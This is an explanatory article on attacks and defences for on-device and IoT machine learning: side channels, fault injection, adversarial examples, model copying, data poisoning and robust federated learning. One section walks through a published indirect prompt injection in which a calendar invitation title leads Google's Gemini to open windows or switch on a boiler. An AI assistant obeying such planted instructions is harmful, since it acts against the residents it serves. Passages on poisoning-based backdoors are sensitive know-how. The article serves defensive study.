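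Deleting data sooner limits the damage further. The Flock logs recorded about 2,400 vehicles a day, so a camera that kept pictures for an hour would hold pictures of around 100 vehicles on average. However, deleting a file often only marks its space as free, so someone who copies the whole storage chip may recover the contents. If the mobile connection fails, a camera with a short storage time also has to keep pictures longer or lose them.

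These measures protect footage and passwords, but researchers have focused more on protecting the model. Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 71 studies of AI running on phones and other devices, published from 2019 to 2025. About a quarter of the attack papers concerned theft of intellectual property such as models, compared with half of the defence papers. Protecting the Flock camera's models better would not have kept its footage and credentials secret.

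### Models inside phone apps

An attacker can often obtain a model from a phone app without stealing a phone. An app that runs a model locally may include the model in its installation file, which anyone can download and unpack. Encrypting the model makes this harder, but the app has to decrypt it before using it, so an attacker can run the app on a phone they control and copy the model from memory.

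Changing the model on somebody else's phone is harder. Android rejects an update whose digital signature does not match the installed app's, so the attacker would normally have to persuade the victim to install an altered copy separately. A study in which researchers replace models in their own copies of apps therefore measures how well the apps resist tampering, not how many users an attacker could reach.

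Devices such as the Flock camera, which are essentially Android phones in a different casing, share these weaknesses. Their apps are not in a public store, but an attacker can get them from a single captured device. On a microcontroller, the model is usually part of the firmware rather than a separate app, so an attacker has to get past the read-out protection or find an unencrypted copy of an update.

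### Power, radio emissions and timing

Even if the ports are locked, an attacker can measure the chip as it runs. Its power use and electromagnetic emissions vary slightly with the operations it performs and the numbers it handles. Huckelberry and colleagues cite an experiment by Batina and colleagues on two small chips, an ARM Cortex-M3 and an Atmel ATmega328P. From the emissions alone, the researchers recovered the numbers of layers, neurons and output classes, the weights, and the activation functions, which are simple calculations applied to each neuron's result. In another experiment, *Leaky Nets*, researchers recovered weights from the power use of several microcontrollers.

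Some of the structure is visible directly in a recording. Repeated calculations make repeated patterns, and different activation functions take different amounts of time. Finding a weight requires statistics. On many chips, handling a number with more ones in its binary form uses slightly more power. Suppose the attacker knows the value of a pixel and wants to find out whether the chip multiplies it by 5 or by 8:

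| Pixel value | Product with weight 5 | Ones | Product with weight 8 | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 (binary 1111) | 4 | 24 (binary 11000) | 2 |
| 13 | 65 (binary 1000001) | 2 | 104 (binary 1101000) | 3 |

If the chip uses more power for pixel value 3 than for 13, the weight is more likely to be 5. Real recordings are noisy, so the attacker may need thousands of them, each with a different known input. The attacker then chooses the weight whose predictions best fit the recordings. Some weights, such as 5 and 10, look alike at first because multiplying by 10 instead of 5 only shifts the binary digits of the result and leaves the number of ones unchanged. However, the two weights have different effects on the running total that the chip calculates next.

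Quantisation makes the search easier. An 8-bit weight has 256 possible values, so testing every value for each of 300,000 weights requires about 77 million comparisons, which an ordinary computer can manage. After finding the first layer's weights, the attacker can calculate that layer's outputs and use them as the known inputs for the next layer.

These experiments do not establish how long the attack would take on the example camera. The ATmega328P can only run networks far smaller than the person detector. Phone processors and dedicated accelerators also differ, because they perform many multiplications at once and the signals overlap.

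Masking, whose overhead the previous section described, counters this analysis directly. Activation functions can also be made to take the same time for every input, but Huckelberry and colleagues cite a finding that multiplications then take twice as long. Varying the chip's voltage at random may add less overhead. In one test, attackers with 200,000 recordings of encryption could not recover the secret from a chip protected in this way. The test did not involve a machine learning model, however, and few ordinary microcontrollers offer the feature. Shielding is simpler but may be less effective.

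If each camera has its own encryption key, an attacker who buys one and recovers its key cannot use that key on any other camera. Separate keys do not protect the model in the same way, because every camera in the fleet normally runs the same weights.

### Induced faults

An attacker can also make the chip miscalculate by briefly disturbing its voltage or clock, or by aiming a laser or an electromagnetic pulse at it. This can make the processor skip an instruction. If the skipped instruction would have stopped the camera because of an invalid signature, the chip will run the attacker's firmware despite secure boot. Huckelberry and colleagues also list theft of keys and wrong classifications as possible results.

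The paper describes the attacks as costly, likely to break the device and dependent on "nation-state level tooling". That may be true of precise laser work, but it is less true of voltage and clock disturbances, which, according to the same paper, attackers often produce with a microcontroller or a reprogrammable chip. The risk of breaking the device also matters less to an attacker who buys several identical cameras.

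Firmware can check a signature twice, so that skipping one instruction does not bypass verification. If an attacker skips a given check once in 100 attempts, and the two checks fail independently, both will fail about once in 10,000 attempts. At one attempt per second, the average time needed rises from under two minutes to nearly three hours. This is a much greater obstacle to a passer-by tampering with a camera on its pole than to a thief who has taken the camera to a workbench.

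Faults can also change the weights. In the earlier quantisation example, the camera stored a weight of 0.3 as 38, or 00100110 in binary. Changing the last bit gives 39, which the chip reads as about 0.307. Changing the first bit, which determines the sign, gives −90, or about −0.71. In a model with 32-bit floating-point weights, changing one bit can turn 0.3 into a number with 39 digits. Quantisation therefore limits the harm from a single changed bit, although several well-chosen changes could still ruin the detector.

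Huckelberry and colleagues cite one demonstration in which changing bits in an image classifier's weights made it less accurate. The weights were in DRAM, separate memory that phones and the example gateway have but the camera lacks, so the result does not apply directly to the camera.

Developers can do little about faults except choose a robust chip. Some microcontrollers monitor their supply voltage to detect disturbances. Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with each group of data, which typically let it repair one wrong bit and detect two. It may miss three or more, and it cannot detect a mistake the processor makes after reading the correct weight.

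## Misleading, copying or exhausting a model through its inputs

An attacker can choose what appears in front of a camera without opening the device. A suitable picture can make the detector give a wrong answer or make the camera waste energy, and a long series of pictures can reveal enough about the detector to build an imitation. Secure boot and encryption don't stop these attacks, because the firmware runs as the manufacturer intended.

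### Adversarial examples

Let x be a picture and f(x) the class that the model correctly assigns to it. An adversarial example is an altered picture x + δ for which

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

The limit ε keeps the alteration hard to notice. Researchers often set it to 8/255, which lets the attacker change each pixel's brightness by up to 8 levels out of 256. A pixel with brightness 120 can then have any value from 112 to 128.

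Such small changes can be enough because their effects add up. Suppose a very simple detector scaled each of the 9,216 pixels in a 96 by 96 picture to between 0 and 1, multiplied it by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, and reported a person if the sum was above zero. An attacker who darkened every pixel with a positive weight by 8 levels out of 255, and brightened the others by the same amount, would lower the sum by 9,216 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 2.9. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the sum by only 0.03.

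A real network is more complicated than one sum, so the attacker uses its gradient, which lists how quickly the model's error grows as each pixel gets brighter. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel by the full ε, in whichever direction increases the error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recalculates the gradient after each one and keeps the total change within the limit. Both methods require the model's weights or a good substitute for them.

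### How quantisation hides the gradient

The rounding in a quantised model turns smooth slopes into staircases. On the flat part of a step the gradient is zero, and at the edge it is undefined. An attacker who can see the model's scores might try to estimate the slope instead, by making a pixel slightly brighter and then slightly darker:

slope ≈ (score when brighter − score when darker) / (difference in brightness)

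If the model rounds scores to multiples of 1/256, unrounded scores of 0.614 and 0.612 both become 157/256, so the estimated slope is zero. Scores of 0.6114 and 0.6112 fall on either side of a rounding boundary and become 157/256 and 156/256, which makes the slope look about 20 times too steep.

This effect, called gradient masking, can make an attack fail even though pictures that would fool the model still exist. A test that uses only such attacks will therefore overstate the model's robustness.

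In *David and Goliath*, Costa and Pinto (2024) tested ten attacks on three small image models, each in 32-bit, 16-bit and 8-bit versions. One model was a person detector built to the specification of the reference detector. Another classified images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. For the CIFAR-10 model, 70% of the estimated gradient values were zero in the 32-bit version and 88% in the 8-bit version.

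Costa and Pinto's results with the Square Attack, which adds random squares to a picture and keeps those that increase the error, show masking clearly. One version of the attack, used directly on the 8-bit CIFAR-10 model, reduced its accuracy only from 87.5% to 82.3%. When they prepared the pictures on the 32-bit model and then gave them to the 8-bit model, its accuracy fell to 29.9%.

The 8-bit person detector was also very vulnerable to some attacks prepared on its 32-bit version. The change per altered value in this table is calculated from the distances that Costa and Pinto report, assuming a pixel scale from 0 to 1:

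| Attack | Typical change, in brightness levels | Accuracy, 32-bit | Accuracy, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| C&W, smallest overall change | 0.3 | 0.1% | 50.5% |
| DeepFool | 0.3 | 7.5% | 69.9% |
| AutoAttack | 0.9 | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| C&W, smallest peak change | 1.2 | 0.0% | 3.3% |

An 8-bit picture stores only whole brightness levels, so rounding removes a change of a third of a level. The picture format would therefore provide much of the protection against the first two attacks, even if the model were not quantised. Changes of about one level survive the rounding and reduce the detector's accuracy from 91% to almost zero.

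Rounding does not fully explain why attacks weaken on the 8-bit detector. An attack called JSMA lost much of its effect there, even though it changed colour values by roughly 30 levels each. It changed only about 46 of the picture's 27,648 values, but still reduced the detector's accuracy to 49%, no better than guessing between two classes.

Costa and Pinto conclude that quantised models are generally more robust because an attacker has to alter a picture more to change the model's answer. Their best evidence comes from the Boundary Attack, which uses only the model's final answer and not its gradients. On CIFAR-10, the attack had to make changes about seven times larger for the 8-bit model than for the 32-bit one. It still reduced accuracy to 6.5%, so quantisation made the alterations more visible but was not a reliable defence.

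### Copying the detector by querying it

The strongest attacks in that study started from the 32-bit model, which normally stays with the manufacturer. An attacker could get the 8-bit version by reading the camera's memory, unless read-out protection blocks it. *Breaking TinyML* (Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with the earlier survey *TinyML Security*, tested whether an attacker could succeed with queries alone.

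Their attacker has the device for a limited time, can feed it digital pictures and sees only the final label, for example from a pin that switches on when the camera detects a person. The attack has three stages:

1. The attacker shows the device 50,000 pictures and records its answers.
2. The attacker trains an imitation on those pictures and answers. It starts from a larger network that already recognises everyday objects, and runs at full precision on an ordinary computer.
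3. The attacker uses FGSM or PGD to make adversarial examples for the imitation, then gives them to the device.

The imitations agreed with the 8-bit CIFAR-10 model on about 83% of pictures and with the 8-bit person detector on 79% to 82%. The team then attacked each model with 1,000 altered pictures, with ε set to 8/255:

| Target | Accuracy before | After FGSM | After PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8-bit | 85.3% | 50.0% | 38.0% |
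| CIFAR-10, 32-bit | 84.8% | 51.1% | 40.2% |
| Person detection, 8-bit | 86.1% | 73.4% | 75.7% |
| Person detection, 32-bit | 86.5% | 75.5% | 74.4% |

Querying the device takes little time. The image sensor in the experiment delivers at most 30 pictures a second, so 50,000 pictures need about 28 minutes. This matches the half hour that Huckelberry and colleagues report for their fastest board. On the slowest board, the CIFAR-10 queries would take 3.4 hours, at about four pictures a second. The team calculated its times from the average of 1,000 queries.

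### Is the attack specific to quantised models?

The results in *Breaking TinyML* do not support its claim to prove that the attack's effectiveness is specific to TinyML hardware. PGD lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 47.3 percentage points for the 8-bit model and 44.6 for the 32-bit one. After the attack, the two models differed by only 22 correct answers out of 1,000. On person detection, PGD did slightly more damage to the 32-bit model.

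The difference comes from the rival attacks, several of which work much better on 32-bit models. The results therefore support a narrower claim, that training an imitation gets around gradient masking. This still matters because a manufacturer could otherwise mistake masking for protection.

The comparison with rival attacks is also weak because *Breaking TinyML* copies their figures from Costa and Pinto, who used models with different starting accuracy and set different limits on the alterations. One version of the Square Attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 5.2 percentage points, but it changed pixels by at most about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.03 for the new attack. The Boundary Attack and GeoDA, which need only the model's final label, did more damage than the new attack. They reduced the 8-bit CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 6.5% and 13.0% respectively, although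 both changed some pixels by more than twice as much as the new attack allows.

Those two attacks need thousands of queries for every picture, whereas the imitation needs 50,000 queries only once. Assuming the attacks need 5,000 queries per picture, the imitation needs fewer queries in total for more than ten pictures. An attacker who wants to disguise a single picture may prefer the older methods.

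### Why person detection held up better

The smaller drop on person detection may falsely reassure the camera's manufacturer. Huckelberry and colleagues suggest that a model with only two classes has a simpler boundary between them, so pictures have to change more to cross it. But Costa and Pinto cut the accuracy of a detector of the same design to 2% or 3% with changes of about one brightness level, whereas *Breaking TinyML* allowed changes of eight.

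A poor imitation is the more likely cause. The imitations of the person detector were only 70% to 72% accurate on ordinary pictures, while the detector itself was 85.6% accurate. They agreed with the detector only about 80% of the time, and two unrelated models that each choose evenly between two classes would agree half the time. The team used about half as many queries as there were training pictures. Doubling the number of queries would take less than an hour on the fastest board and might produce a considerably more dangerous imitation.

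However, the experiment gave the attacker an unusual advantage, because the 50,000 pictures came from the target's training data. Someone who buys the example camera does not have the manufacturer's private pictures and would have to collect similar ones. *Breaking TinyML* does not measure how much worse the imitation would then be.

### Making queries slower or less useful

A manufacturer can limit how often the detector runs. At one picture every five seconds, 50,000 queries would take almost three days instead of half an hour. The limit needs no extra memory, but the camera may miss somebody who walks past quickly. The limit also does little against a buyer who can leave a camera running for days. A cloud service can count each customer's queries and block unusual numbers of them, although an attacker may spread the queries over several accounts.

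Hiding a model's answers takes more than encrypting them. *TinyML Security*, by Huckelberry and colleagues, recommends encrypting outputs as a first line of defence, but the attacker in *Breaking TinyML* may also infer answers from power use or the timing of Wi-Fi packets. If a camera sends a message only when it detects a person, the message reveals the detection even if its contents are encrypted. Sending messages of equal length at fixed intervals would hide the detection, but it would use the radio more and drain the battery faster.

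### Injected pictures and printed patterns

*Breaking TinyML* tested its adversarial pictures on real hardware, but a second microcontroller replaced the image sensor and sent them to the chip as digital files, so they never passed through a lens. An attacker with this much access to an installed camera does not need adversarial examples, because they can replay a picture of the empty doorway. The method is more useful for preparing an attack on other cameras that run the same model.

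*Breaking TinyML* warns in its introduction about reusable stickers and printed clothing, but it calculated a new alteration for each picture and printed none of them. Costa and Pinto also worked only with digital pictures. A printed pattern has to keep working as the distance, angle and light change, and it cannot alter the background. Attackers therefore usually put a conspicuous pattern in one area instead of making invisible changes.

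Such patterns have worked in the real world against larger models. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and their target model misread it in 84.8% of video frames filmed from a moving vehicle. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) printed a patch that could hide a person from a widely used person detector if the person held it in the right position.

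The example camera's low resolution might make such a patch harder to use. If a person 1.7 metres tall fills half the height of a 96-pixel picture, a patch 40 centimetres square covers only about 11 by 11 pixels. Fine details would disappear, but a coarse pattern could still work. Rounding to 8 bits offers little protection, because a patch changes pixels by far more than one brightness level. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) proposes a defence against patches specifically for quantised networks.

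### What the defences cost

Tsiatsikas and colleagues found no defence papers on adversarial attacks in their review of on-device AI, but Costa and Pinto tried six general defences on their small models. Four of them are training methods, which add no work on the device but can cost a lot of accuracy on ordinary pictures, as these results for the 8-bit versions show:

| Training method | Person detection | CIFAR-10 | Coffee plant disease |
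|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.0% | 87.5% | 97.0% |
| Defensive distillation | 82.9% | 82.6% | 95.0% |
| PGD adversarial training | 78.5% | 81.8% | 96.0% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 74.8% | 85.6% | 97.4% |
| Sinkhorn adversarial training | 77.9% | 81.3% | 95.1% |

Defensive distillation trains a second model on the first model's graded scores, so that small input changes affect its output less. The other three methods, PGD, ensemble and Sinkhorn training, are forms of adversarial training. PGD training takes its adversarial examples from the model itself, while ensemble training takes them from other models. Sinkhorn training is a variant of PGD training that also brings the model's internal representations of original and altered pictures closer together.

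PGD training raised the person detector's error rate on ordinary pictures from 9.0% to 21.5%, but it also raised the detector's accuracy under the C&W attack from 3.3% to 42.6%. If all mistakes mattered equally, the training would be worthwhile only when about a quarter or more of all pictures came from such an attacker. Missing one burglar may matter far more than raising many false alarms, but a detector that is wrong about one ordinary picture in five is hard to sell.

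Feature squeezing leaves the model unchanged and filters each picture before classification, reducing the number of colour levels and smoothing neighbouring pixels. With this filter, the 8-bit person detector correctly classified 95.3% of the pictures generated by AutoAttack, compared with 2.2% without it. On the larger coffee plant pictures, accuracy with the same defence was only 14.4%.

The figure for person detection is probably too optimistic, because Costa and Pinto reused pictures prepared against the unprotected models and did not let the attacker adapt to the filter. An attacker who buys the camera can test pictures with the filter in place. The method also needs a microcontroller with hardware support for signal processing or floating-point arithmetic. Costa and Pinto expect the extra computation to be insignificant when the method is combined with adversarial training, but they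 give no measured running time.

Pixel Defend, the sixth defence, uses a second neural network to reconstruct a clean picture. That network has more than two million parameters, so even at 8 bits each it would fill the 2 MB of storage on the example camera's board. Pixel Defend was less accurate than feature squeezing against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, at 55.2% compared with 70.6%.

### Finding out whether a picture was in the training data

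Membership inference uses a model's answers to find out whether a particular record was in its training data. Models are often more confident about examples they have already seen. In the simplest form of the attack, the attacker guesses that a record was used if the model's error on it is below a chosen threshold. For example, a detector might give a score of 0.99 to a training picture and 0.85 to a similar new one, and a threshold between the two scores would separate them.

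In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2017), Shokri, Stronati and colleagues tested this attack on models they had trained on shopping records using commercial cloud services. The attack's median accuracy was 94% against a model from Google's service and 74% against one from Amazon's, compared with 50% for guessing. Those models returned scores and ran in data centres, so the figures do not apply to a microcontroller.

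For the example camera, a successful attack could reveal that the manufacturer had kept and used pictures from a certain building. The attacker must already have a copy of the picture, which limits the harm. Returning only "person" or "no person" removes the easiest clue, but an attacker can still add increasing amounts of noise to the picture until the answer changes, and training pictures may withstand more noise. This takes many queries per picture, so the query limits that slow down model copying also help here. Avoiding overfitting, where a model learns its training examples too closely, also reduces the leak.

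### Draining the battery

The example detector is a fixed network that does the same calculations for every input, so a picture normally cannot make it work longer. But an attacker can make it run more often or trigger the energy-intensive steps that follow a detection. A printed figure swinging in the wind could wake the camera and produce an alert every minute. If each alert started a new certificate handshake, the battery from the earlier calculation would last at most 39 days.

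The camera can keep its connection open and limit itself to one alert while the same object remains in view. A minimum interval between alerts also limits the drain, but it may delay the alert about a real visitor. Systems that wake a larger model after a first detection need similar limits.

Some models use more energy on certain inputs. In *Sponge Examples* (2021), Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues searched for inputs that maximise energy use and reported increases of 10 to 200 times. Language models are especially vulnerable because the computation they need grows with the length of the text they process and produce. This is a greater concern for a gateway or cloud service than for the example camera.

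### Calendar invitations that open windows

Language models that control devices receive the user's request and outside material, such as an email, as text in the same input. An attacker can hide instructions in the outside material, a method called indirect prompt injection. This attack requires no gradients, model weights or access to the device.

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, used it to operate smart-home equipment through Google's Gemini assistant. They put instructions in the title of a calendar invitation and sent it to their own test accounts. The attack then took these steps:

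1. The user asks Gemini about upcoming events.
2. The assistant's calendar component reads the titles and passes them to the central language model.
3. The hidden text tells the model to wait until the user types a word such as "thanks", and then to use Google Home.
4. The user thanks the assistant, and Gemini opens the windows, switches on the boiler or turns on the lights.

The delay got around Google's rule that only the central model could start other components. The calendar component could not open a window itself, but its output became part of the central model's input, and the later "thanks" made the action look like a response to the user. The window motor received a valid command from an authorised assistant, so encryption and secure boot would not have stopped it.

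The attacker needed only the victim's email address and a calendar that accepted the invitation. The invitation remains in the calendar, and *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) notes that a later question about events can activate the instructions again, though this is not guaranteed. Nassi and colleagues published videos of working attacks but no success rates, so their study shows that the method was possible in early 2025 but not how reliably it worked.

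They rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical, although the ratings listed in their text give 10 out of 14, or 71%. They rated opening the windows as critical because it could let in a burglar or let someone photograph the resident.

### Google's response

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. In a statement that June, Google described the techniques as "theoretical", which fits poorly with the videos, but said it had treated the fixes as a high priority. It had added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links and classifiers that look for injected instructions. Google said, without giving results, that it had tested these measures extensively and deployed them for all users before the research became public.

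The study estimates that suitable defences would reduce the risks to between very low and medium, but it did not test this by attacking the improved assistant. Nassi and colleagues instead score six factors, such as the equipment and knowledge an attacker needs, from 0 to 3 and take the average. The original attack scores 2.5, or "very likely". They assume that beating the defences would take AI expertise, a cluster of graphics processors and months of work, which lowers the score to 1.17, just below the 1.2 threshold, so the attack counts as "unlikely". One more point on any factor would raise the average to 1.33 and return the risk of an attacker opening the windows from medium to high.

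A confirmation protects the user only if the language model cannot give it and the user reads it. For a window or door lock, the check is safest in ordinary software outside the model, such as a home hub that waits for the user to press a button in an app. Nassi and colleagues also suggest preventing the assistant from starting other components once it has read outside material. This would have blocked the calendar attack, but it would also block a legitimate request to check when guests arrive and turn on the heating beforehand.

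## Learning from devices that may be compromised

Data poisoning, which means deliberately corrupting the data a model learns from, can affect every camera in the fleet, while tampering with the model on one camera affects only one doorway.

### Uploaded pictures

*Edge Learning for 6G-enabled Internet of Things* (Ferrag, Friha and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes centralised from federated learning. In centralised learning, devices upload their data to a server that trains the model. In federated learning, devices keep their data and send model updates instead. The example manufacturer uses centralised learning.

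How much an attacker can do with uploads depends on who labels the pictures. If the cameras label their own, a hacked camera can swap "person" and "no person". Human labellers would correct the swap, but the attacker still chooses what to upload. The attacker could send thousands of pictures of an empty doorway with a yellow square on the wall, all correctly labelled "no person". These may teach the detector that a yellow square means nobody is there, which is a backdoor that ordinary tests would miss.

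Limiting how much each device can upload reduces the share of training data that hacked devices can supply. Suppose ten cameras in a fleet of 10,000 are hacked and the honest ones upload 50 pictures each. If the hacked cameras upload 5,000 each, they supply 9% of the training data, but a limit of 50 per camera reduces that to 0.1%. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) found in *Back to the Drawing Board* that a limit of this kind was highly effective against data poisoning in simulated federated learning.

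### One round of federated averaging

Google's Gboard keyboard and Apple's Siri use federated learning, according to Shejwalkar and colleagues. The example fleet could use it too, but the gateways would have to do the training, because an update for all 300,000 weights takes 1.2 MB at 32 bits each, almost twice the RAM of the camera's chip.

The usual method is federated averaging. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, describe a round roughly as follows:

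1. The server picks some gateways at random and sends them the current model.
2. Each gateway trains the model on its own pictures.
3. Each gateway subtracts the old weights from the new ones and returns the difference, called an update.
4. The server waits for a fixed time, ignores late updates and combines the rest.

The server combines them with this formula:

new model = old model + w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + wₖΔₖ, with wᵢ = nᵢ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ)

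Δᵢ is the update from gateway i, and nᵢ is the number of pictures it trained on. Suppose a weight is 0.30, one gateway sends an update of +0.02 after training on 100 pictures, and another sends −0.01 after training on 300. The combined change is 0.25 × 0.02 − 0.75 × 0.01 = −0.0025, so the new weight is 0.2975.

If the gateways report their own picture counts, a hacked one can falsify its count. Suppose nine honest gateways report 100 pictures each and send an update of 1, while a hacked one reports 9,100 pictures and sends 101. The hacked gateway gets 91% of the weight, and the weighted average is 92. Filters that weight updates by data size have the same weakness. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026), a study of hospitals that train models together, points out that the breaking point of these filters depends on the attacker's share of the data instead of the number of attackers.

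### Averages that withstand bad updates

Now suppose all ten gateways have equal influence. Nine send an update of 1 and the hacked one sends 101. The mean is 11, so the hacked gateway has moved the weight eleven times as far as it should. The median, or middle value, is still 1.

Researchers call a participant Byzantine if an attack or a fault may cause it to send anything. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that no rule based on a weighted sum of the updates tolerates even one such participant. For example, an attacker who controls one gateway and knows that the other nine updates add up to 9 can send −59 to make the mean −5, and can produce any other mean in the same way.

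| Rule | Result in the example | Bad participants tolerated among n | What the server must know or assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 11 | none | – |
| Median | 1 | fewer than half | honest updates are similar |
| Trimmed mean | 1 | fewer than half | honest updates are similar; number of bad participants |
| Krum | 1 | at most (n − 3)/2 | honest updates are very similar; number of bad participants |

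The median and trimmed mean treat every weight separately. The trimmed mean allows for m bad participants by discarding the m largest and m smallest values of each weight and averaging the rest. *Secure Distributed On-Device Learning Networks With Byzantine Adversaries* (2019) notes that the server therefore needs the value of m, which is rarely known in practice.

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) mathematically compares the errors of the trimmed mean and the median. If a share α of N participants is compromised and each participant has s training samples, the trimmed mean's error grows roughly as α/√s + 1/√(sN), leaving out constants and logarithms. Adding participants shrinks only the second term, so a larger fleet does not reduce the error caused by a fixed share of compromised participants. The median's error has an extra term of 1/s, but the median needs weaker assumptions.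 With 10,000 gateways, 100 training pictures on each and 1% of gateways compromised, the two shared terms are 0.001 each and the median's extra term is 0.01, so the median is a poor choice when each participant has little data.

Krum compares whole updates. To allow for f bad participants among n, the server adds up the squared distances from each update to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and keeps the update with the lowest total. In the example, with f = 1, an honest update scores 0 and the hacked one scores 7 × 100² = 70,000. With ten gateways, Krum can tolerate at most three attackers.

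Krum's mathematical guarantee also requires honest updates to be very similar. With ten participants, the condition in *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) requires the variance of honest updates to be less than 1/23 of the squared length of their true average if one participant is bad, and less than 1/83 if three are. Krum also discards everything the other honest participants have learned. Multi-Krum reduces this waste by averaging several of the best-scoring updates. Engineers preferred it for years before *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) supplied a proof that it works.

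### Honest updates that look malicious

IoT devices rarely produce similar updates, because each one observes different surroundings. Suppose one of the ten gateways serves a camera facing a snowy yard. That gateway sends 5 for a weight that matters only in snow, and the others send 0. The mean is 0.5, but the median, the trimmed mean and Krum all give 0, so the shared model never learns about snow. The numbers have the same pattern as in the attack, so no calculation on them alone can distinguish the two cases.

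Varied data also help the attacker. Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* that when honest updates are widely scattered, a malicious one can pass as an unusual honest one. Averaging each update with its nearest neighbours before filtering partly solves this problem.

The loss of accuracy depends heavily on the aggregation rule. Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated 1,000 participants with varied CIFAR-10 pictures. Plain averaging and the trimmed mean both reached 86.6% accuracy, Multi-Krum 86.2% and the median 84.2%, but Krum only 46.9%.

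*FedTether* (Al-Masri, 2026) proposes a filter that reduces the influence of clear outliers only. It measures each update's squared distance from the median update and converts it into a score relative to the typical distance. Updates that score up to 3 keep their full influence. A score of 4 reduces an update's influence to 14% of normal, and a score of 5 reduces it to 2%. If no score exceeds 3, the result is the same as ordinary federated averaging.

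Al-Masri simulated ten participants, three of them malicious, with varied CIFAR-10 pictures. These are the final accuracies, where guessing would give 10%:

| Rule | Small shifts within the normal spread | Reversed updates | Large random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 68.1% | 55.1% | 9.4% |
| Median | 49.2% | 46.9% | 71.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.0% | 47.2% | 9.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 38.7% | 55.2% | 72.6% |
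| FedTether, fixed setting | 68.5% | 60.0% | 72.4% |

The trimmed mean's failure against noise is suspicious, because removing three values at each end would have eliminated every extreme value from three attackers. The experiment probably removed fewer. Multi-Krum fell to 14.8% with four attackers sending small shifts, but Krum's condition requires at least 11 participants for four attackers, and there were only ten.

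FedTether also performed well with 50 participants, 15 of them malicious, when only 20 took part in each round. Its accuracy was 60.1%, compared with 61.2% for the mean and 22.5% for Multi-Krum. However, the attackers in these tests did not cooperate or adapt to the filter. Al-Masri argues that a lone attacker who keeps the score below 3 can do only limited harm, but leaves groups that shift the median to future work. The accuracies are also averages, so accuracy might still be lower for the snowy yard.

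### What an update reveals

Federated learning keeps pictures out of the data centre, but the model updates that devices send can reveal them. Suppose a neuron multiplies its inputs x₁ and x₂ by two weights and adds a constant. If its error signal is e, one training step on one picture changes the weights in proportion to e·x₁ and e·x₂, and the constant in proportion to e. If these three values are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, dividing the first two by the third gives the inputs, 0.2 and 0.8. If those inputs are pixels, the server recovers part of the picture exactly.

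Recovering a training picture from a device's update takes more work when the detector has many layers. An attacker can start with a random picture, calculate the update it would cause and adjust the picture until that update matches the one the device sent. Sen and Dasgupta cite work by Zhu and colleagues that reconstructed original training samples from updates. Training on many pictures before sending an update makes reconstruction harder because the update mixes their effects.

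Differential privacy limits the influence of any single record and adds random noise. The noise reduces accuracy less in a large fleet because averaging cancels much of it. If each gateway adds noise with a standard deviation of 1, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of 0.1 over 100 gateways and 0.01 over 10,000. Dang and colleagues warn that accuracy suffers most for participants with little data and for rare classes, which filters also tend to discard. The noise may also hide weak signs of poisoning.

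### Hiding updates from the server

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the updates without learning any single one. In the original design, which *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (2026) summarises, each pair of participants agrees on a random number, or mask. One adds it and the other subtracts it:

| Gateway | Update | Mask shared by A and B | Mask shared by A and C | Mask shared by B and C | Sent |
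|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +40 | −15 | – | 26 |
| B | 1 | −40 | – | +7 | −32 |
| C | 101 | – | +15 | −7 | 109 |

The sent values add up to 103, the same as the real updates. If C loses its connection before sending, the values from A and B add up to −6 instead of 2, so a practical protocol needs a way to remove the leftover masks. Real systems also use arithmetic that wraps around, which makes every sent value look random.

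The server now has only the total, so it can't tell that C sent 101, and it can't calculate a median or the distances for Krum. Privacy is still incomplete. If A, B and C take part in one round and only A and B in the next, the server can roughly estimate C's update from the difference between the totals. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) cites research in which a server inferred private data from sums over many rounds.

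*Armadillo* keeps updates private while filtering out extreme values. Each participant encrypts its update and attaches a mathematical proof that the numbers lie within agreed limits. The server can check the proof without learning the numbers. If the limit is 2, an update of 101 fails the check, but the hacked gateway can still send 2, which moves the mean of ten updates from 1 to 1.1. The protocol needs three exchanges per round, compared with 9 to 13 for the closest earlier design. Fewer exchanges help because devices drop out while the server waits. In a simulation with 1,000 participants, allowing for 10% to drop out, a round took 37 to 55 seconds, while the earlier design took at least 203 to 341 seconds.

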